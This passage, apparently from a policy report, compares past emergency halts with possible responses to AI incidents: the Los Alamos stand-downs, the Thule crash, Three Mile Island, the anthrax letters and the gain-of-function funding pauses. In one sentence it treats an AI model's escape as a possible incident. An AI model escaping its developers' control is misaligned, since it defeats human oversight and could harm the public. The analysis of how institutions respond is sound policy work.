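Many programmes fell behind. The final design review for a refurbished submarine warhead, the W76, came three months late. Repairs slipped by six months at a large X-ray facility that photographs mock weapons as they implode. Sandia could not build 300 neutron generators, a component of every nuclear weapon, because Los Alamos had stopped supplying a part. Some international nuclear inspectors went into the field without a training course Los Alamos would have given them.

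Managers, who had an interest in playing down the disruption, told GAO that almost all programmes had recovered by the end of September 2005 and that the weapons programme had changed only one major delivery date. They had caught up partly by dropping some tests and leaving less time to analyse others, which added risk. At the time of the audit, the test results had not revealed any problems.

### The six questions

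| | 1999 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Weapons codes copied to an unclassified network and to tapes; separately, information on the W88 | None, though staff believed two classified disks were missing |
| Whose act | Lee copied the codes; nobody established who leaked the W88 information | Employees who registered disks that did not exist and falsified an inventory |
| Harm people could see | None | A student's eye injury, unrelated to the disks |
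| Days to the first binding act | 28, from the search of Lee's office to the computer shutdown | 16, to the Energy Department's order; the director had acted after 8 |
| What it stopped | Classified computing at three laboratories | Use of removable classified media across the department; the director's own order stopped nearly all work at Los Alamos |
| For how long | Two weeks, until the laboratories had added safeguards | Up to six weeks at almost all other sites; up to ten months at Los Alamos, with repairs before each restart |

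The 28 days apply only to Lee's copying. For the W88 leak, the wait for a first security order was more than a year.

### Why a halt was possible

Los Alamos was unusually easy to stop. It was a single site, and its director could order a stand-down. The NNSA at first questioned his authority to do so, but later decided that running the laboratory prudently could include suspending work. Stand-downs were also routine in the Energy Department. Los Alamos had shut part of its plutonium facility after an accident in 2003, and the department already had rules for restarting nuclear facilities. The measure was therefore available before the crisis, which fits Kingdon's point about having a workable proposal ready.

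The federal government, which paid for nearly all the laboratory's work, continued its funding and agreed to cover almost all the costs of the stand-down, disputing only $14.3 million. It did punish the University of California by cutting its management fee to $2.9 million out of a possible $8.7 million, CBS News reported. The two Republicans who led the House's oversight of the laboratory supported the halt and objected mainly to taxpayers paying for it, according to a committee press release, *Los Alamos Culture, Management Still a Concern, Witnesses Say*.

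The most important reason Los Alamos could stop work was probably that no rival stood to gain much from the delay. The United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, and the laboratory's main job was to keep existing ones reliable. Other laboratories could take over some urgent work. Even in 1999, when China was the suspected thief, Clinton could point out that it had fewer than two dozen long-range nuclear weapons while America had over 6,000. A frontier AI company would find it much harder to stop, since its competitors would carry on and nobody has promised to pay its idle staff.

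### Acting before the facts were known

In hindsight, the disks did not justify stopping work, because they never existed. But in mid-July Nanos had records indicating that they did, and a signed inventory that matched those records. If the disks had been real, waiting for proof could have given someone more time to take them out of the country.

The breadth of the halt is harder to defend on security grounds. The first order, on 15 July, already covered all removable classified media, so it addressed the apparent risk from the missing disks. Closing the rest of the laboratory made sense only as a response to its safety record. A director concerned purely with security could have kept the narrower halt and reviewed it in August, when investigators began to doubt that the disks existed.

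The wider halt had some benefits. Besides the repairs, the laboratory destroyed about 15,000 pieces of removable classified media and moved the remaining 20,000 into guarded libraries. It is less clear whether people's habits changed. GAO counted at least three further serious safety incidents after the stand-down began, and its *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) reports that a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information in 2006.

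Some precautions are also much easier to undo than others. The laboratories lost two weeks to the 1999 computer shutdown. Lee was detained for nine months, also on the basis of incomplete facts, and nobody could give him that time back. Suspicion can justify a short, narrow halt, but it is a poor reason to take any step that officials cannot reverse.

A theft of model weights would probably be even harder to confirm. Copying leaves the original in place, so a company might have to infer the theft from access logs or unusual network traffic, and those records could be as wrong as the inventory at Los Alamos. The company might never act if it waited for certainty, but if it stopped all work at each alarm, it would sometimes do so over a theft that never happened, and its managers would probably hesitate longer the next time.

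## The Thule bomber crash and Three Mile Island

Missing data led to the stand-downs at Los Alamos, but in two other American nuclear cases the technology went wrong, so they are more like a model's escape than a theft. In January 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule Air Base in Greenland, and the next day the United States stopped flying nuclear weapons on routine alert. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and the federal regulator stopped licensing new reactors for up to eleven months. Radiation killed few people, if any, in either case.

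Orders for new American reactors had collapsed four years before the Three Mile Island accident, although many people blame the accident for the end of American reactor building.

### Thule and the end of airborne alert

In the 1950s American planners feared that a surprise Soviet attack would destroy their bombers on the ground. Strategic Air Command, which ran the air force's nuclear bombers, therefore kept some in the air with bombs aboard, up to 12 at a time according to Nukestrat's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*. From 1961 the programme was code-named Chrome Dome.

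The bomber that crashed on 21 January 1968 had been circling above Thule to watch over a radar that would warn of Soviet missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011) recounts that the crew had put extra seat cushions too close to a heat source. The cabin filled with smoke and the crew bailed out, but one of them died. When the plane hit the sea ice, the conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered radioactive debris, but there was no nuclear explosion, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records.

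The day after the Thule crash, Strategic Air Command ordered nuclear weapons off its alert aircraft. No investigation could have got far by then, so most of the reasons for removing them must have existed before the crash.

One was a record of crashes. Three bombers in the programme had crashed in the United States with nuclear weapons aboard between 1961 and 1964. Then, on 17 January 1966, a bomber collided with its refuelling plane over Palomares, a village on the Spanish coast, killing seven airmen. Three of the bomber's four bombs fell on land, where the damaged ones released plutonium, and the navy took 80 days to recover the fourth from the sea. The missions supported from Spain ended that year, but the others continued. The severity of the accident can't explain why only Thule ended the programme, because Palomares contaminated farmland beside a village and Thule contaminated Arctic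 ice.

The flights had also become less useful. In 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed cutting them because the warning radar was fully working, missiles could do the bombers' job, and the cut would save $123 million a year. Strategic Air Command and the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected, and the two sides settled on four bombers a day, although Air & Space Forces Magazine dates that reduction to before Palomares. Four bombers added little to the planned missile force. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, on the budget for 1968, recommended keeping 1,000 Minuteman missiles and planning for 31 submarines armed with the new Poseidon missile.

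The third reason was Denmark, which governed Greenland and had a policy against nuclear weapons on its territory. The crash came less than 48 hours before a Danish national election. On 22 January Prime Minister Jens Otto Krag said there could be no flights over Greenland with nuclear weapons aboard. American officials had understood Danish policy differently, and the two governments negotiated for four months before reaching a new agreement. It is hard to say how much Danish anger contributed to the American order, since both came on the same day, but the anger would have made resuming the flights awkward.

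The clean-up took until September. Crews shipped 237,000 cubic feet of radioactive snow, ice and water to the United States, and American and Danish officials concluded that the contamination was no hazard to people. Some of the workers later sought compensation for illnesses they blamed on radiation.

The halt was limited. Bombers stayed on alert on the ground, and planes without nuclear weapons still flew a mission to monitor Thule in 1969, on a route that avoided Greenland's airspace. Planners also prepared a way to put armed bombers back in the air during a crisis. According to Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains declassified documents, President Richard Nixon's administration used it in October 1969. The administration secretly flew nuclear-armed bombers over northern Alaska for several days, in the hope of making the Soviet Union more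 helpful in the Vietnam negotiations. The military needed nobody else's consent, so it could stop the flights in a day and restart them without telling the public.

### What failed at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a pressure relief valve in Three Mile Island's Unit 2 reactor stuck open and let cooling water escape. The instruments did not show clearly what was happening, and the operators failed to realise that the reactor was losing coolant. When the emergency cooling system came on as designed, the operators reduced its flow to a trickle. About half of the core melted, but the containment around the reactor held. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, describes the accident in *The Nuclear Power Debate, 1963–1975*, a history that also covers events after the dates in its title.

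The worst public alarm came later, over a bubble of hydrogen in the reactor vessel. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, worried that it might explode. His staff eventually worked out that the vessel held too little oxygen for that, but the press had already run headlines warning of a "hydrogen explosion". About 144,000 people left over five days, although the governor had advised only pregnant women and small children to leave.

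Very little radiation got out. Of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor, fewer than 20 escaped. The NRC estimates that the 2 million people in the area received an average of about 1 millirem above the usual background, compared with about 6 millirem from a chest X-ray. Memorial University's *Radiation Exposure & Dosimetry at Three Mile Island Accident* quotes a maximum dose of under 100 millirem for a person at the edge of the site, which is less than a year's natural background in that part of Pennsylvania. Health studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident, although at least one re-evaluation of the data came to a different conclusion.

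President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. It reported in October 1979 and put most of the blame on people and organisations, including the NRC, rather than on equipment. The valve had caused a fairly small fault, which poorly prepared operators turned into a severe one. According to the NRC's history, similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had gathered the information and passed it on. Ortega's proposal for reporting AI incidents, including near-misses, is meant to prevent the same failure to share information.

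### A pause of eleven months or less

After the accident the NRC stopped granting operating licences to finished reactors, though no single date marks the start. It issued no operating licences in 1979, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, but it issued two construction permits that year. On 7 December Carter said that the NRC had indicated it would pause both licences and permits "to devote its full attention to putting its house in order".

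Carter endorsed the pause but wanted it over within six months, because new plants would reduce the country's dependence on foreign oil. A letter from the NRC (1980) to a member of the public quotes his statement and describes what followed. On 28 February 1980 the commissioners approved a licence for the first reactor at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee to load fuel and run low-power tests. The first full-power licence followed in August, for a reactor at North Anna in Virginia. The pause therefore lasted at most eleven months for low-power testing and about seventeen for full operation.

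Licensing restarted before the reforms were complete. In its letter of 17 April, the NRC said it was still preparing the plan that would list the required changes and their deadlines. By then it had licensed Sequoyah and was considering several similar cases. The president's deadline and the need for electricity clearly influenced the timing, although the restriction to low power limited the risk and the NRC presumably had a good idea of the main faults. At Los Alamos in 2004, by contrast, the laboratory had to fix the most urgent problems in each activity before restarting it.

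The NRC could easily impose the pause because no reactor could start without a licence. It only had to withhold approval, rather than find the dangerous projects and order each one to stop. Proposals to license AI models would try to reproduce this advantage. There was no general shutdown of plants that already had licences, and polls showed that the public did not want to close them. American reactors produced 8 per cent less electricity in 1979 than in 1978. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which was down for refuelling at the time of the accident, did not get permission to restart until 1985.

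### New rules and an industry inspector

The new rules required better training, testing and licensing of operators. The NRC stationed at least two of its inspectors at every plant site, set up an office to study data from working reactors, and paid more attention to small faults. It had previously concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, which did not happen at Three Mile Island.

Each company also had to prepare an evacuation plan for everyone within ten miles of its plant. The NRC could not force neighbouring governments to take part, so they were unexpectedly able to obstruct a plant by refusing. New York State refused to cooperate over Shoreham, a new plant on Long Island, and its owner eventually agreed not to run it. Massachusetts also refused to cooperate over Seabrook, just across its border with New Hampshire, but in 1988 the NRC changed its rules to accept plans drawn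 up by the company alone, and Seabrook got its licence in 1990.

The companies also responded, founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, following the Kemeny Commission's recommendations. INPO inspects plants and scores each from 1 (the best) to 4. Only the industry funds it, and it keeps its results private. Secrecy probably makes plant managers more candid with inspectors, but it means the public can't check whether a low score leads to improvement.

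Most of these changes did not need a new law, so a regulator could make them with its existing powers while politicians were still divided. That may be why Birkland, who was interested mainly in Congress, saw less concrete results from the accident.

### Did the accident end reactor building?

*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* quotes a 2006 New York Times Magazine article that found the real story more complicated than the "received wisdom" that the American nuclear industry began a long decline immediately after Three Mile Island. The Energy Information Administration's annual figures, added up in four-year periods, show why.

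| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Full-power licences issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–74 | 129 | 16 | 38 |
| 1975–78 | 13 | 37 | 17 |
| 1979–82 | 0 | 48 | 10 |
| 1983–86 | 0 | 16 | 23 |
| 1987–90 | 0 | 4 | 16 |

Reactor orders fell from 28 in 1974 to 4 in 1975, with only 2 in 1978. Of the 124 cancellations recorded up to 2003, 53 came before 1979. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, count slightly differently and put 40 per cent of cancellations before the accident, and they argue that the industry already faced serious economic problems.

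Meanwhile, the number of working reactors kept growing, from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 at the end of 1990, because companies finished many of the plants they had begun in the 1970s. Nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from 11 to 19 per cent over the same period. These figures are difficult to reconcile with Poberejsky and Gex (2024), who argue that the accident halted the growth of the reactor fleet and put the United States off course for 1,000 plants by 2000. American companies had only ever ordered 259 reactors, so the country was far from being on course for 1,000 in 1979.

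Slower growth in demand for electricity best explains the timing. Dividing nuclear output by its share of the total shows that American electricity production grew by roughly a fifth between 1970 and 1973. It then took five years to grow by another fifth, and hardly grew between 1978 and 1982. Many of the 108 reactors that companies had ordered from 1972 to 1974 turned out to be unnecessary.

But weak demand would have hurt every kind of power station, and POWER's *The Big Picture* lists competition from coal and trouble financing construction among the nuclear industry's problems in the 1970s. Nuclear plants took many years to build, so high interest rates added a lot to their cost. ENR's *Feds Approve New Nuclear Powerplant Units in Georgia* says cost overruns led companies to scrap plants halfway through construction. By 1983 the industry had spent about $10 billion on projects it then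 abandoned. Weak demand probably explains most of the missing orders, but cost better explains why companies abandoned plants they had already started.

Cost is also where the accident's effect is hardest to separate from the other causes. Yankee Rowe, a small plant in Massachusetts that opened in 1960, cost about $39 million. Seabrook cost over $6 billion, more than twenty times as much for each unit of capacity, before allowing for inflation. Part of that increase came from delays, some of them caused by the fight over evacuation plans, which the accident had made compulsory. Some of the 71 cancellations from 1979 onwards might not have happened without the accident, but nobody can say how many. One poll after the accident found, for the first time, more people opposed to new reactors than in favour, which probably made it harder for the industry to recover.

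The accident may therefore have deepened and prolonged the decline, but it did not start it. Other causes also prolonged it. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* attributes the absence of new construction starts between 1977 and 2013 largely to cheaper gas and earlier construction delays. The association represents the nuclear industry and has a reason to play down the accident, although it does call Three Mile Island a major setback.

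### The six questions

| | Thule | Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A bomber and four hydrogen bombs, with plutonium spread over the ice | A reactor, and much of the public's trust in the industry |
| Whose act | No adversary; the crew stored cushions near a heater | No adversary; a valve failed and the operators misread the fault |
| Harm people could see | One dead airman and contaminated ice | An evacuation, but no injuries |
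| Days to the first binding act | 1 | No more than 254, since the licensing pause was in force by 7 December |
| What it stopped | Routine flights with nuclear weapons aboard | New operating licences and, later, construction permits |
| For how long | Permanently, except for several days in October 1969 | At most eleven months, until low-power licensing resumed with reforms still under way |

The decades without new reactors do not belong in the last row, because no government imposed them. Companies stopped ordering plants for their own reasons, and they remained free to apply for permits after the pause. AI development could similarly slow after an incident if customers left or lenders lost confidence, and people might later blame the incident. The best check, as with reactors, would be whether orders for chips and data centres had begun to fall before the incident.

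## The anthrax letters of 2001 and the laboratory lapses of 2014

In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The government then tightened the rules on who could hold dangerous germs and paid for many more laboratories to study them. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories admitted that they had mishandled anthrax, smallpox and bird flu. Nobody fell ill, but the government then stopped funding one kind of virus research for more than three years.

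Blame explains these responses better than the amount of harm does. If harm drove policy, we would expect the opposite responses. In 2001 officials feared a foreign enemy, and more research seemed a good defence. In 2014 the laboratories were at fault. The FBI eventually concluded that the anthrax had also come from an American laboratory, but by then the expansion of research was years old.

### Where the anthrax came from

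The first known letters, postmarked 18 September 2001, went to NBC News and the New York Post. Another probably went to a publisher in Florida, where a photo editor named Robert Stevens fell ill. Officials announced on 4 October that he had anthrax, and he died the next day. Two more letters, postmarked 9 October, went to Senators Thomas Daschle and Patrick Leahy.

The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) reports that 22 people contracted anthrax. Eleven of them inhaled the spores, and five of those eleven died, including two postal workers in Washington. About 10,000 others took antibiotics as a precaution. The letters contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms. The Postal Service had to close a large sorting centre in Washington for 26 months and another in New Jersey for almost three and a half years.

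For years investigators did not know whether they were looking for a foreign state, a terrorist group or one person. The spores were of the Ames strain, which scientists had isolated in Texas in 1981 and sent to USAMRIID, the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. The FBI's interest in Steven Hatfill, who had worked there, became widely known in August 2002. The FBI later cleared him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the batch it came to suspect was the source.

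Genetic tests led the FBI to that batch in 2007, a flask of spores labelled RMR-1029 that a USAMRIID scientist named Bruce Ivins had created and looked after. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone, citing the flask and his late hours in the laboratory just before each mailing. It also argued that he had a motive, because his life's work had seemed likely to fail without some unexpected event. If that was his motive, the surge in biodefence spending was roughly the result he wanted.

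No court tested this case. The FBI had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review its laboratory work. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) summarises the review. The committee agreed that the mailed spores were the Ames strain and that their genetic similarities to the spores in the flask were consistent with the FBI's finding that they came from it. But it found that the FBI had not properly explored other explanations, such as two batches developing the same mutations independently. If the mailed spores did come from the flask, somebody must have grown them further after taking them out. The committee took no position on whether Ivins was guilty.

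Nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of the Ames strain since the one in 1981, so the spores almost certainly came from a laboratory's stock. The doubts are mostly about which laboratory it was and which person was responsible.

### Tighter rules and many more laboratories

Congress first regulated dangerous germs in 1996, after the Oklahoma City bombing. The law covered only transfers between laboratories, so a laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped any did not have to register.

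The Patriot Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 26 October 2001, made it a crime for certain people, including those with criminal records, to transport or receive the listed germs and toxins, known as *select agents*. It was mainly a response to September 11, and Congress would have passed it without the anthrax letters. The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 was more specific. It extended the rules, which already covered transfers of select agents, to possessing and using them. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*, the resulting regulations took effect on 7 February 2003.

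GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) reports that a laboratory must now register, write plans for security, safety and emergencies, keep records, accept unannounced inspections, and report any theft, loss or release. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. An organisation that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to $500,000 per violation, and an individual up to $250,000 or five years in prison. By April 2009 the CDC, the federal public health agency, had referred 48 organisations for possible penalties, and 13 had received fines totalling about $2 million.

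These rules probably would not have stopped Ivins. The FBI's check searches databases for things like criminal convictions and involuntary psychiatric commitments of more than 30 days. A respected army scientist with a troubled private life could easily pass it. Some agencies added programmes to judge whether staff were reliable, but GAO found that nobody had evaluated those programmes.

Meanwhile the government was spending $1 billion a year on new biodefence research. Much of this work needs a high-containment laboratory. Biosafety level 3 (BSL-3) is for germs such as anthrax that can spread through the air and kill, and level 4 (BSL-4) is for viruses such as Ebola.

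| | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-3 laboratories in state public health systems | 69 (2001) | 139 (2003) |
| BSL-3 laboratories registered with the CDC | 415 (2004) | 1,362 (2008) |
| BSL-4 laboratories in operation | 5 (2004) | 7 (2009), with 6 more to come |
| People with approved access to select agents | 8,335 (2004) | 10,365 (2008) |

These figures probably overstate the growth somewhat. The registered total nearly doubled between 2004 and 2005, and some of that increase may have come from existing laboratories catching up with new paperwork. Other laboratories had no select agents and never appeared in the count. The expansion also began in the 1990s, though GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) says it accelerated after the letters.

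No agency was responsible for deciding how many laboratories the country needed, or for adding up the risk. GAO thought the total risk must have grown, since every laboratory has some chance of an accident. If each of *n* laboratories independently has a probability *p* of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were one in a thousand, a figure chosen for illustration, 415 laboratories would have a 34 per cent chance of at least one serious accident in a year, and 1,362 would have a 74 per cent chance. To offset the growth in numbers, better equipment would have had to cut each laboratory's risk by more than two thirds. The White House science office disputed both the expansion and the extra risk.

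The government had started the expansion when it feared an outside attacker, and continued it after the FBI concluded that the attacker was Ivins, one of the government's own scientists. A 2010 executive order led to stricter security rules in October 2012 for people handling the most dangerous agents, and the number of registered laboratories had meanwhile reached 1,495.

### From a closed laboratory to a funding pause

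On 13 June 2014 staff at the CDC in Atlanta discovered that one of its laboratories had sent anthrax samples to less secure laboratories without making sure the bacteria were dead. Dozens of employees may have been exposed. The CDC closed the laboratory responsible three days later.

On 1 July a government scientist found vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. Only two laboratories in the world, one of them at the CDC, are supposed to have the virus. Then the CDC disclosed that its influenza laboratory had contaminated a sample of fairly mild bird flu with the deadly H5N1 strain and shipped it to another government laboratory. On 11 July the CDC closed the influenza laboratory too. It also stopped shipping high-hazard material until an advisory committee could review its procedures,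 as Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reported.

These measures addressed the faults fairly directly, but the next one had a different target. On 17 October the White House and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that the government would release no new money for certain *gain-of-function* experiments, which alter a virus so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease. The pause, set out in HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), covered work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals through the air. SARS and MERS are coronaviruses that cause severe lung disease.

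None of the summer's lapses had involved an experiment of this kind, but HHS said they had led the government to reconsider how it weighed risks and benefits. The reasoning is sound but limited. If the country's most respected laboratories could lose track of smallpox, they could also let out an engineered flu virus, which might start a pandemic because flu, unlike anthrax, spreads from person to person. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a prominent critic of the experiments, made the same connection, saying that accident after accident had come from "human mistakes" and not from the engineering.

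During the pause, researchers could still study and monitor natural viruses, work with isolated genes, and run computer models. Government officials asked laboratories with other sources of money to join the pause, but did not require them to.

### Twenty-one projects

The NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect and wrote to the scientists in charge, asking them to assess whether it applied to their work. The government could stop contract work immediately. For work funded by grants, the pause was at first only voluntary, since the researchers already had their money, but the NIH could withhold the next instalment.

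In at least one case, which later became notorious, officials decided that a grant for coronavirus research involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology might fall under the pause. A 2016 letter published by Judicial Watch (2022), a conservative group that sues for government records, shows that they decided this after reading the latest progress report and held back the money due on 1 June until they could review the work. According to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, the NIH's reviewers then let the project go ahead without checking some of their assumptions. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against such research, so its account is not neutral. Still, both documents show how much depended on a few officials deciding what counted as gain-of-function, more than a year and a half after the pause began.

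The pause ultimately covered 21 projects, 10 of which later received exemptions, according to Francis Collins, then the NIH's director. Five of the exempt projects concerned influenza and five MERS, TheBlaze (2017) reported. The first exemptions came within two months. KPBS's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014) describes scientists who were adapting the MERS virus to infect mice so they could test vaccines and drugs on the animals. They argued that their changes would make the virus worse for mice but probably not for people. This persuaded even Thomas Inglesby, a critic of the bird flu experiments. An exemption required work to be "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. The scientists' argument was about safety, so the NIH may have applied the test loosely, or the pause may have been too broad.

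The other 11 projects fared worse. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist with American funding, received stop-work orders in October 2014 and did not seek an exemption. By the end of the pause, Collins considered the remaining studies "probably obsolete", according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, so the temporary pause had become more or less permanent for them.

### How the pause ended

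HHS had planned to finish within a year, with six months for expert advice and three for writing a policy, but it took 38 months. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal panel, commissioned a risk assessment of about 1,000 pages. NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) was still a draft in May 2016. The board finished in June, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. HHS published its new review framework on 19 December 2017, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day.

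CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* lists the criteria a department-level panel would apply under the framework, including whether the research was scientifically sound, whether the potential benefits justified the risks, and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The framework largely confirmed Fouchier's 2014 prediction that putting numbers on the risks and benefits would be nearly impossible, and that the outcome would be "a judgment call by someone, somewhere".

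The framework also disappointed people who had wanted the pause. Lipsitch called it "a small step forward" but saw a gap in its question about safer methods. Only a dangerous experiment can establish whether a particular strain could easily become contagious, so a researcher trying to find that out will always pass that part of the review. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist, objected that the framework did not require the benefits to outweigh the risks. Inglesby would have preferred to see the reviews working before funding resumed. Collins did not think much had changed, and told reporters that the policy was "just a way of regularizing the process", according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

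The government did at least adopt a policy before lifting the pause, as it had set out to do at the start. The licensing pause after Three Mile Island ended sooner, with its reforms incomplete, because the country wanted the electricity. There was little pressure to resume the flu experiments quickly, because few people outside virology noticed any downside to waiting.

### Why this pause was possible

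Officials and scientists had already been arguing for and against such experiments for three years when the CDC found its live anthrax. In 2011 two teams, led by Fouchier and by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had altered H5N1 so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. NSABB at first tried to keep the details out of print, but both papers appeared in 2012.

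On 14 July 2014, three days after the CDC stopped its shipments, Lipsitch and other scientists calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group cited the recent lapses and urged governments to curtail experiments that created potential pandemic viruses until somebody had assessed the risks. The October pause did nearly what they had proposed. In Kingdon's terms, the group's members were policy entrepreneurs who had a solution ready when the problem arose.

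Even so, the pause was not inevitable, and it surprised many researchers. A month earlier, in September 2014, the government had issued new guidelines on research with possible military or terrorist uses, and experts criticised it for leaving out gain-of-function work, according to Newsday's *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments*. The pause seems to have come when it did because of the lapses, and to have targeted gain-of-function work because of the older dispute.

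The pause was also easy to carry out. The government funded the experiments, so it could stop them by withholding the money, without a new law or inspectors to find hidden laboratories. The pause affected only 21 projects, so they had few defenders, and none of them earned a company billions of dollars. But this kind of control reaches only publicly funded work. Lipsitch wanted the moratorium to cover privately funded experiments, which would have required different powers. Frontier AI companies raise most of their money from investors and customers, so the American government could not halt their training runs by withholding funds.

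### When scientists stopped themselves

Biologists had paused their own work twice before. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on conditions for resuming most of the work. The NIH turned those conditions into guidelines in 1976.

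The ferret experiments led to the second moratorium. In January 2012 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop such work on H5N1 for 60 days. The pause lasted about a year while governments reviewed their safety rules (Akst, *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*).

Neither moratorium followed an accident. The scientists had seen what their own methods could do, and their fields were small enough that a few dozen people could speak for most of the laboratories involved. They also resumed work on terms they had helped to write. The main difference in 2014 was that the government stopped the work of some of the same flu researchers and would decide when it could restart. The AI companies that paused parts of their own work in 2026 were closer to the earlier moratoria.

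### The six questions

| | Anthrax letters | Laboratory lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Spores, very probably from a laboratory's stock | Control over samples of anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 |
| Whose act | An army scientist, according to the FBI | No adversary; careless staff and poor record-keeping |
| Harm people could see | Five deaths, 17 other illnesses and contaminated buildings | None |
| Days to the first binding act | 22, from the first announced case to the Patriot Act; 251 to the Bioterrorism Act | 3, to the closure of the CDC's anthrax laboratory; 126 to the funding pause |
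| What it stopped | Access to select agents by barred people and, later, unregistered laboratories; no class of research | One laboratory's work; later, shipments from the CDC and federal money for one class of experiment |
| For how long | The rules are permanent | 38 months for the funding pause, though 10 of 21 projects restarted earlier |

The count for the 2001 letters excludes the sorting centres, which the Postal Service closed within three weeks because they were contaminated with spores. For the 2014 case, time is measured from the discovery of the anthrax lapse on 13 June. CDC staff had shipped the contaminated flu sample months earlier, but senior managers heard about it only in July.

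### The order of May 2025

The next federal halt came without a new accident, when President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025 directing the NIH and other agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. The main concern was the disputed hypothesis that COVID-19 had come from a laboratory in Wuhan. That hypothesis had barely affected policy by the end of 2023. The evidence had not become decisive since then, but the government had changed hands, and the new administration included people who had long believed the hypothesis. In Kingdon's terms, the politics stream opened a window years after the event.

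The order allowed 120 days for writing the new policy, but the work took almost 15 months. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH's director, announced the policy on 28 July 2026 (Salgado, *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research*, 2026). The fullest account is *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

The policy is much broader than the 2014 pause, which covered three groups of viruses. It appears to cover every pathogen, and it bans federal funding outright for seven kinds of research. These include making a pathogen more transmissible or better at evading the immune system, and recreating extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus. Another is research on *mirror life*, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms, which might threaten all existing life. An independent board will review doubtful projects,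 which the agencies funding them previously did. Violators can lose their federal grants and be barred from new federal life sciences grants for up to five years.

Even Lipsitch, after more than a decade of asking for stricter rules, worries that the vague wording could make the policy too loose in some cases and too strict in others. The suspensions give some support to the second worry. Agencies had halted 40 projects in 2025, and about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable. Some of the halted work was on antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen. In *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026), other specialists say that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Supporters could reply that the 2014 pause was narrow and full of exemptions,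 and that, by Collins's own account, the framework replacing it had changed little.

In August 2026 the NIH also proposed to replace the guidelines that grew out of the 1974 moratorium. The new guidelines, described in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would cover all biological hazards instead of only altered DNA, and would relax the rules for low-risk work. Agencies had until late November to explain how they would apply the July policy, and the 40 projects were to stay suspended in the meantime. The administration also wants to control risky, privately funded research, but it needs a law from Congress to do so.

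## Stolen NSA hacking tools, SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline

Software is much easier to copy than a germ or a bomb, so computer security offers the closest precedents for stolen AI model weights. In 2016 and 2017, a group that nobody has publicly identified released hacking tools belonging to the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence service. North Korea and Russia built one of them into attacks that cost hospitals and businesses around the world billions of dollars. The American government responded by publishing its rules on keeping software flaws secret, but there is no public sign that it stopped making such tools.

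Two later intrusions led to firmer rules. In December 2020 Americans learned that Russian spies had entered federal agencies' networks through software made by SolarWinds, and an executive order followed five months later. In May 2021 criminals attacked the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline, and drivers in the eastern United States ran short of fuel. Within three weeks, the federal government issued the first mandatory cybersecurity rules for pipeline companies.

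### The Shadow Brokers

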